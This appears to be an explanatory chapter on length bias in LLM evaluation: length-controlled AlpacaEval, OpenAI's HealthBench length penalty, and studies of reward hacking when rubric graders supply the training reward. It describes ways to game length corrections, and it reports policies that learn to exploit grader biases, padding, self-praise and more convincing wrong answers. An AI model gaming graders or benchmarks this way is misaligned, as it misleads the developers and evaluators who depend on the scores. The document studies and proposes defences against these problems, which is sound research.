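If longer answers earn higher scores, a developer can climb a leaderboard by prompting a model to write more. Some benchmarks therefore publish a length-controlled score, which estimates what a model's answers would have earned at a standard length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for the chat benchmark that Hu and colleagues used in their tests of detail. OpenAI now applies a simpler correction to HealthBench, and Anthropic has adopted it.

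AlpacaEval's creators originally made no allowance for length, because people in the data they had analysed showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard and developers could tune their models to score well on it. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 was both the judge and the baseline, as in Hu and colleagues' tests. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

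### Setting the length difference to zero

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the judge gives a probability that a model's answer is better than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these probabilities, with one term each for the model, the length difference and the question:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

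The logistic function turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is how much better the model is than the baseline overall. $\Delta L$ is how much longer the model's answer is, and $\phi_m$ is how strongly length affects its chance of winning. The last term accounts for questions that are hard for the baseline, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of question $x$.

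The tanh function makes the effect of length level off. The effect is 0.76 times $\phi_m$ when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 times $\phi_m$ when it is two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds $\phi_m$.

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled score by setting $\Delta L$ to zero, which removes the length term, and averaging the resulting predictions over all the questions. Suppose $\phi_m$ is 1, an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms add up to -0.5. The predicted chance of winning is then 56% with the length term and 38% without it.

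A length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 60% of the time, the other wins 40%. Dividing a score by answer length would not preserve these properties.

The table shows how far a one-sentence prompt could still move a model's score after the correction.

| Model | Raw score, concise | Raw score, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
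|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and well for the baseline model, but less well for the others. The score gap between concise and detailed answers fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June version of GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues report that sensitivity to these prompts fell from 25% to 10%. However, their measure divides the spread of a model's scores by its average score, and the correction raised most of the averages, which also lowers the measure. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because the detailed answers probably contained more useful information.

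The correction also changed the rankings. The June version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while a model from Snorkel whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight. Open models trained on preference data lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

Dubois and colleagues checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may favour long answers too, in which case removing all of the length bias would eventually make the two rankings agree less. The rise in agreement suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, at least across the models on this leaderboard. Hu and colleagues found no such difference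 when they compared GPT-4 with human raters on a single model's answers. The two results are compatible if some models on the leaderboard had been tuned to score well with the judge.

### Gaming the correction

Correcting for length can create new ways to cheat. A developer could cut every answer down to a few characters, except for the good ones that are already about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose whenever its answer was short and win whenever the lengths matched, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled score was 25.9%.

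Their defence is to keep $\phi_m$ close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the cheating score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

The defence probably leaves length bias in the score when a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's. The length term is then almost the same for every question, so the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. With $\phi_m$ kept small, it will attribute much of the model's advantage to quality.

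An alternative called the length-balanced win rate is easier to understand but much easier to game. It is the equally weighted average of a model's win rate on questions where its answer was longer than the baseline's and its win rate on questions where its answer was shorter. A developer can truncate the model's weak answers so that only strong ones remain in the longer group, which still counts for half the score even if it contains few answers. The same attack raised this score by 40.8 points.

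### OpenAI's penalty per character

HealthBench grades each reply alone, so there is no baseline answer to match. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the report it published with two new ChatGPT models, every reply is instead compared with a fixed length of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words. On a scale of 0 to 100, the adjusted score is

$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - s \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

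where $L$ is the average length in characters and $s$ is the penalty for each extra 500. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters earn a bonus at the same rate. The last column of the table gives the bonus for a reply of no length at all, which is the most the formula can add.

| Benchmark | Penalty per extra 500 characters | Largest possible bonus |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
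| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

OpenAI estimated these penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. This is better than comparing wordy models with terse ones, because the same model writes both the long and the short replies. But a model set to write more will usually add facts and warnings as well as padding, so the penalty includes the value of useful content and does not measure length bias alone.

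Length adjustment makes more sense as a penalty for extra text. On HealthBench, an extra 500 characters must add more than 2.99 points before adjustment to raise the adjusted score. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add something valuable. It argues for a penalty because longer answers also have more chances to satisfy a rubric, and because unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians.

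GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models in the August report, scored 56.6 on HealthBench Professional with replies averaging 2,894 characters. That is 894 characters over the target, so the penalty is 1.47 × 894 / 500, or 2.6 points, and the adjusted score is 54.0. The same adjustment lowers the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, from 40.7 to 38.4. The new model leads by 15.9 points before the adjustment and 15.6 after it, so length explains almost none of the improvement.

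On the original HealthBench, the adjustment matters much more.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

OpenAI reports that Sol improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points, of which 1.2 come from meeting the rubrics better and 2.4 from writing less. Luna, the smaller model, scored 0.2 points below GPT-5.5 Instant on the rubrics but 1.9 above it after the adjustment for length. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every evaluation is therefore true only of the adjusted scores.

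Luna's lead on the adjusted score comes from its shorter answers, but a reader who sees only that score might think Luna is more medically accurate. The improvement is still real. If Luna can do about as well as GPT-5.5 Instant in 355 fewer characters, many readers would call it the better model.

### Current scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same penalties for a newer set of models. Anthropic applied OpenAI's method to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and to Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The table combines their results.

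| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |

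GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher here than in the August report, probably because OpenAI tested a different version of the model or let it reason for longer.

Among OpenAI's own models, adjusting for length moves Astra from third to first on HealthBench and GPT-5.5 from second to fourth, though some of the reversals involve differences too small to mean much. The order on HealthBench Professional stays the same. OpenAI considers Professional more informative because it better predicts results on the company's other health tests, and believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models.

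The two Claude models lose the most from length adjustment. Opus 5 drops by 9.3 points on HealthBench and 13.6 on Professional. If Anthropic used OpenAI's published penalties, its scores imply that replies on Professional averaged about 6,100 characters for Fable 5.1 and 6,600 for Opus 5. Astra's averaged 3,185. Both Claude models lead Astra on raw scores, by 6.0 and 5.2 points, but fall behind it after the adjustment.

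The comparison between companies is rough, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that two graders gave the same answers scores about three points apart, which suggests that the choice of grader alone could account for a gap like the 2.6 points between Astra and Fable 5.1. Ansari and colleagues found that judges also tend to favour their own answers, and a Claude grader may somewhat favour other Claude models too.

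### One penalty for every model

OpenAI's fixed penalty assumes that every model gains the same number of points from writing more, whereas AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length effect, $\phi_m$, for each model. Nobody can change the fixed penalty by truncating bad answers, but it may not suit models from other companies. If extra text earns Claude fewer points than it earns GPT, the formula deducts too much from Claude's score, and if it earns Claude more, the formula deducts too little.

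The penalties vary widely with the questions, from 0.20 points on Consensus to 3.92 on Hard, so they very likely vary with the model too. They probably also depend on the grader, since some graders credit a criterion far more readily than others.

The penalty at which any two models swap ranks is the difference in their raw scores divided by the difference in their answer lengths, measured in units of 500 characters.

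| Raw leader | Adjusted leader | Benchmark | Penalty at which the lead changes | OpenAI's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, by 0.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna, by 1.9 | HealthBench | 0.28 | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 5, by 0.4 | Claude Fable 5.1, by 2.2 | HealthBench | 0.46 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, by 1.8 | GPT-6 Astra, by 1.3 | HealthBench | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, by 6.0 | GPT-6 Astra, by 2.6 | Professional | 1.02 | 1.47 |

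The first two reversals would hold even if the right penalty were a fifth of OpenAI's figure. The last is the most fragile, because a penalty about 30% smaller than OpenAI's would leave Astra and Fable 5.1 tied. OpenAI's figure is also least certain to apply there, because the comparison involves another company's model and another company's grader.

Developers could settle this cheaply by running each company's models at several verbosity settings with one grader and publishing a length penalty for each company. Until they do, the raw score and average length are worth reading alongside the adjusted score. OpenAI publishes all three, so readers can apply a different penalty.

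### A straight line and a fixed target

The formula also assumes that the tenth paragraph of a reply adds as much to the score as the second. This is unlikely, because a rubric has a limited number of positive criteria and a long reply will have met the easy ones by then. Dubois and colleagues built diminishing returns into their regression for a similar reason.

The assumption does little harm among OpenAI's models, whose replies on Professional averaged between 2,285 and 3,818 characters in the two reports. It matters more for replies of 6,000 characters. If extra length improves scores less by that point, a straight line subtracts more points than the extra text added, and the Claude models' adjusted scores underestimate what they would have scored at 2,000 characters. A straight line is easier to defend as a penalty for taking up the reader's time, because each extra paragraph takes a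 clinician time to read, however long the reply already is.

The 2,000-character target looks more arbitrary than the penalty, but it has no effect on rankings. Raising it to 3,000 would add 2.94 points to every model's score on Professional and leave the gaps between them unchanged. The target does affect how people read a single score, since Fable 5.1's 62.1 would become 65.0 without any change in its answers.

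A fixed length target also doesn't account for differences between tasks. HealthBench Professional includes documentation and research tasks as well as clinical questions, and a referral letter may need to be far longer than an answer about a dose. Because the adjustment is linear, a model that writes 500 characters for one question and 3,500 for another gets the same total adjustment as a model that writes 2,000 for both. Fitting the length to the task can therefore improve a model's score only through the rubric.

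### Points for being brief and wrong

The bonus for short replies depends only on their length. On HealthBench Hard, a one-line reply that met none of the criteria would receive nearly 16 points, almost half of Astra's raw score of 34.2. Serious models don't write such replies, but the same rule applies to ordinary ones. A developer can raise a model's adjusted score by cutting any passage that adds fewer points than the bonus for omitting it, which could include a warning that the rubric's writer did not think to ask for.

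HealthBench's length adjustment can improve or worsen the ranking of the paracetamol answers. The short, correct answer is about 200 characters long, and the 440-word answer recommending 8 grams would be about 2,500. If the rubric has no criterion against recommending more than 4 grams, the long answer wins on raw points, 71.4 to 60.7. The adjustment adds 10.8 points to the short answer and takes 3.0 from the long one, so the correct answer wins, 71.5 to 68.4.

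The right answer wins here only because it is short. If the two systems swapped doses, so that the 40-word reply recommended 8 grams and the long one recommended 4, the length adjustment would still add 10.8 points to the short reply and take 3.0 from the long one. The long reply would score higher, but only because the rubric gives 8 points for stating the correct limit. If the rubric had no item on the dose, the swap would not affect the scores, and the short reply would win despite recommending a dangerous dose.

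### Errors that take up no extra space

A length correction uses only the grader's score and the reply's length. Changing "4 grams" to "8 grams" leaves the length the same, and changing "possibly" to "definitely" adds two characters, which lowers the adjusted HealthBench score by about 0.01 points. If the grader misses the error, as rubric graders usually did in Farrow and colleagues' experiments, the length adjustment won't correct for it.

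AlpacaEval's regression has a similar weakness. It attributes everything that length does not explain to differences between the models or the questions. If a judge prefers confident wording, a model that always sounds confident will get a higher $\theta_m$, and its tone will raise its length-controlled score even if its answers are no better.

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other biases to the regression as extra features, and the number of hedges could be one of them. The score would then estimate how a model would have done if it had hedged as often as the baseline. This would stop a judge's dislike of hedging from affecting the ranking, but it would treat a justified "probably" and an evasive one alike. Only a measure that accounts for whether the claim was true, such as the Brier score, can distinguish them.

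The same problem would arise on a coding leaderboard. The comment "correct code", which led Moon and colleagues' judges to accept more wrong programs, is only 12 characters long, so a length correction would have little effect on it. Unused functions add much more text, and a length correction might offset their effect if it matched the direction of the judge's bias. A fixed penalty on long programs would partly correct Gemini 2.0 Flash, which unused functions made more lenient, but it would worsen the bias of GPT-4o, which they made stricter. A regression like AlpacaEval's could adapt to either judge, because it estimates the effect of length from the judge's own verdicts and the estimate can be negative.

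OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among the aims of its health work. The length adjustment cannot reward this, but a HealthBench rubric can when a physician has written a criterion for it.

Developers have to measure factual errors separately. In the August report, OpenAI used a model judge with web access to look for false claims in replies to difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, even though its raw HealthBench score was 0.2 points lower. The prompts differed from HealthBench's and only some were medical, but this suggests that a model can become much more accurate with hardly any change in its rubric score. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines several benchmarks into one ranking, measures how well models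 avoid making things up as well as their medical knowledge and clinical reasoning.

Length can distort these measures as well. OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of replies that contain at least one false claim. Adding safe, obvious statements to a reply lowers the share of false claims without removing any errors. But the share of replies with a false claim tends to rise with length, because each added claim could be false.

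## What models learn when such graders supply the reward

A leaderboard can subtract a length penalty after grading. In training, the grader's scores change the model itself, so the model can learn to write in the style the grader favours.

During training with a grader, the policy writes several answers to one question, and the grader scores each of them. The training software then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of questions, usually with the same grader throughout.

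Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. In the version that Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, sets out, the policy writes eight answers, and an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8) + \delta}$$

$\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer with a correct dose and padding has a positive advantage, the update reinforces both. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and an optional penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started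 from.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small bias into a large update. Suppose four answers to the paracetamol question are equally good, but one contains an unneeded summary, and the grader gives that one 0.61 and the others 0.60. The answer with the summary gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if the rewards were 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. Real groups usually contain larger differences in quality, so the bias matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

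The updates also compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy adds a summary to 10% of its answers and each update multiplies the odds of a summary by 1.05. The policy would add a summary to 56% of its answers after 50 updates and to 94% after 100 updates. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

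### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how much of a policy's progress came from its grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a reference panel on 92.1% of medical verdicts.

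The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It applied the same rubrics to the same answers but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected:

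$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

| Domain | Weak grader, first check to last | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

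By the end of the medical run, the weak grader was giving nearly two thirds of its new credit for things that no panel member could find in the answers. This share rose by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It showed no upward trend with the strong grader.

HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. The one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

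Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that was merely on topic. These proportions were almost the same for both graders, but the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. A long answer probably gives a grader more chances to make mistakes of these kinds, though the classification did not test that.

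### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

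In the comparison without rubrics, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 | -0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 | -1.38 |
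| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 | -0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 | -0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. On HealthBench, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444, and the score rose by 9.6 points out of 100. OpenAI's length penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters would remove 8.2 of those points, leaving a gain of 1.4. OpenAI derived that penalty from its own models, so it may not fit this one, but most of the improvement could come from longer answers.

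The reference judges are also models, and may miss the same flaws as the training graders. Their good agreement with human graders was shown for verdicts on single criteria, not for the overall ratings made without rubrics. For those ratings, the judges were also instructed to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it directs their attention to the trained model's main weakness. The recent judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding without such a prompt.

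Correctness scores may have fallen simply because the trained model made more claims at a similar error rate. The scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors was supposed to get a 5, and one with three or four a 3, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. As the model met more of the criteria that reward added content, it made more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of -0.01). More false claims are still worse for a patient, because any one of them could cause harm.

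### Criteria that reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves caused much of the damage. They used a model to sort 12,956 rubric criteria into two groups. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented study.

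Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while its share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A rubric can easily reward a stock disclaimer, but one doesn't show whether the model is unsure about the claim that matters.

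The imbalance is hard to avoid because no rubric can list every way an answer could be wrong, as Farrow and colleagues showed by injecting errors. In the invented paracetamol rubric, five of the six criteria are presence-based. A policy that never learns the right dose can still learn to earn 20 of the 28 points by covering spacing, alcohol, other products and the signs of an overdose.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria to see whether the harm disappeared. The declines were smaller on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria have 22.5% of the weight. But the same trained model produced both sets of answers, so the difference must come from the questions rather than from training on a better rubric.

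### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reproduced the reversal with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. It also tested whether the cause was compensatory scoring, which lets easy points make up for a serious failing. The researchers kept the criteria and changed how the grader combined them.

The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the ordinary rubric score. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training.

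| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points for each criterion added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. ProRubric improves only slightly on plain grouping, and a single overall score did just as well in medicine.

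One test case was the message "My baby has a fever." The model whose reward was a sum of points replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The ProRubric model met both criteria with a reply of 5,300 characters.

The problem was visible in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, similar to the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase.

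Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, which suggests that length alone did not cause the decline. The test is incomplete because the answers were originally four times as long as the untrained model's, and would still be more than twice as long after the cut. But ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, longer than the shortened ones must have been, and scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness. The content of the extra text evidently mattered as well.

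Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up points cannot be the only cause of the loss. No reinforcement learning method in the comparison regained the untrained model's level of appropriateness without losing its gains in coverage. Training the model to imitate the sample answers supplied with the rubrics did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3, but the model's score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

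The effect varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Rubric training can also shorten answers. In an instruction-following experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), average length fell by 33% while the number of answers with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, which a model can often meet without adding facts.

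### Dropping criteria and stopping early

A rubric is easier to game when it rewards the same things at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore hid a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

Without this change, Yang and colleagues' results closely resembled those of Mahmoud and colleagues, which is useful confirmation even though the two papers come from the same company and share an author. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested it on HealthBench's hard questions. The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

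Hiding half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It made little difference to each model's best score. In medicine, a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have done slightly better than one who trained to the end with half the criteria hidden.

The peak is hard to find because the training grader's score never shows it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so developers can afford to use it only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to produce the same answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap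 was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

### Biases planted on purpose

A real grader may have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues added one known bias at a time to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). Their reward was the ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a particular feature. The features were certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

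Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the grader's bias in six of eight combinations of bias and training dataset, which was either HealthBench or an instruction-following dataset. It never exploited the bias towards blessings in the instruction-following runs or the bias towards the format on HealthBench, perhaps because it too rarely produced those features by chance.

| Reward on HealthBench | Start of hacking (step) | HealthBench score afterwards |
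|---|---|---|
| No training | | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | | 47.4 |
| Rubric plus certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Rubric plus blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Rubric plus self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise is the closest of these to confident wording. It did the most damage, leaving the model worse than before training, and took the longest to appear. Wang and colleagues found that a policy exploits a feature sooner when good answers tend to contain it early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, so training on the rubric initially discouraged it.

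This pattern is tentative because there are only six cases, but it suggests that a policy would easily find a bias towards length, since longer answers often meet more criteria. Wang and colleagues did not test this by planting a length bias. The bonus of 0.5 was also much larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn, but not how much it would learn from an ordinary grader.

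Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Each run contained only one bias, so real training runs may be harder to diagnose.

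### Training without a rubric

Policies can also exploit a judge that has no rubric. In July 2026, Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* described a "hidden-anchor audit". The anchor is an exact check against the right answer, which is hidden from both the policy and the judge.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers instead of scores, to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate did not widen.

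Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer without its usual reasoning. This matters because a judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers:

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can be at most 0.80, and it reached about 0.74. In a test where the model could reason and started with 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

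The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so longer answers don't explain the result. These answers looked tidy but contained faulty arithmetic. Judges from other developers were also more likely to accept them, so the policy had not just learned one judge's quirks. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same inflation, but there the answers got longer. A policy can apparently make errors more convincing with either shorter or longer answers.

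Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being graded largely fixed the problem. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer and check. This fix requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that software can match exactly, and most medical advice has no such answer.

### Code graded by a model

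Comparable training results on code are scarce, partly because developers usually have tests, which are a better source of reward than a model's judgment. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises basing the reward on running the code whenever tests exist. Adding a model's score to the tests may not help much. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a conventional rubric score combined with unit tests did not beat unit tests alone on two of four benchmarks.

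In the closest match to the medical experiments, Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write code, using a model judge's verdicts as the reward. Training raised the scores from two judges, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, by 0.24 to 1.43 percentage points. Both judges had already passed the untrained model on more than 95% of problems, because a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any one of 32 attempts. Fetanat found faults in the test software and withheld the results of running the code, so it is not yet known whether the trained models wrote better programs.

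A follow-up shows that such a judge's score can be a poor measure of whether code works. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) reloaded one of the judge-trained models and had it write 128 programs for each problem. This time 66.9% of the programs were not valid Python, mostly because of an unmatched bracket. The larger judge still accepted at least one program for 96.4% of the problems, whereas at least one passed the tests for 28.3%. The tests were too harsh, since many prompts left out the function name that the tests required, but the missing names don't explain the invalid Python.

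This may not have been reward hacking. A model trained with test results as its reward failed in the same way, and the answers saved from the original run had almost no invalid code. Fetanat doesn't suspect any particular cause and recommends reporting the share of programs that parse alongside any judge's score.

Zhou tested code by selection instead of training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When the judge selected the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Training, like selection, favours programs the judge rates highly, so training a policy against this judge would probably widen the gap too.

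A reward model can work well for code if its scores track correctness. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on records of coding agents' work, labelled by whether the final program passed its tests. An agent trained using the reward model's scores solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, than one trained using tests alone.

Two early reward models from the same team were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one but collapsed with the other. Checking only the top-ranked attempt would have missed two weaknesses in the second model: it was worse at separating working attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were about three times further from the real chances of success.

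## Removing length and confidence from reward models

Shum and colleagues could label their training data with test results. Most reward models learn from preferences instead, and the preferred answer in a pair tends to be the longer one. If the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons, a reward model that had learned nothing else could reduce its training loss by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

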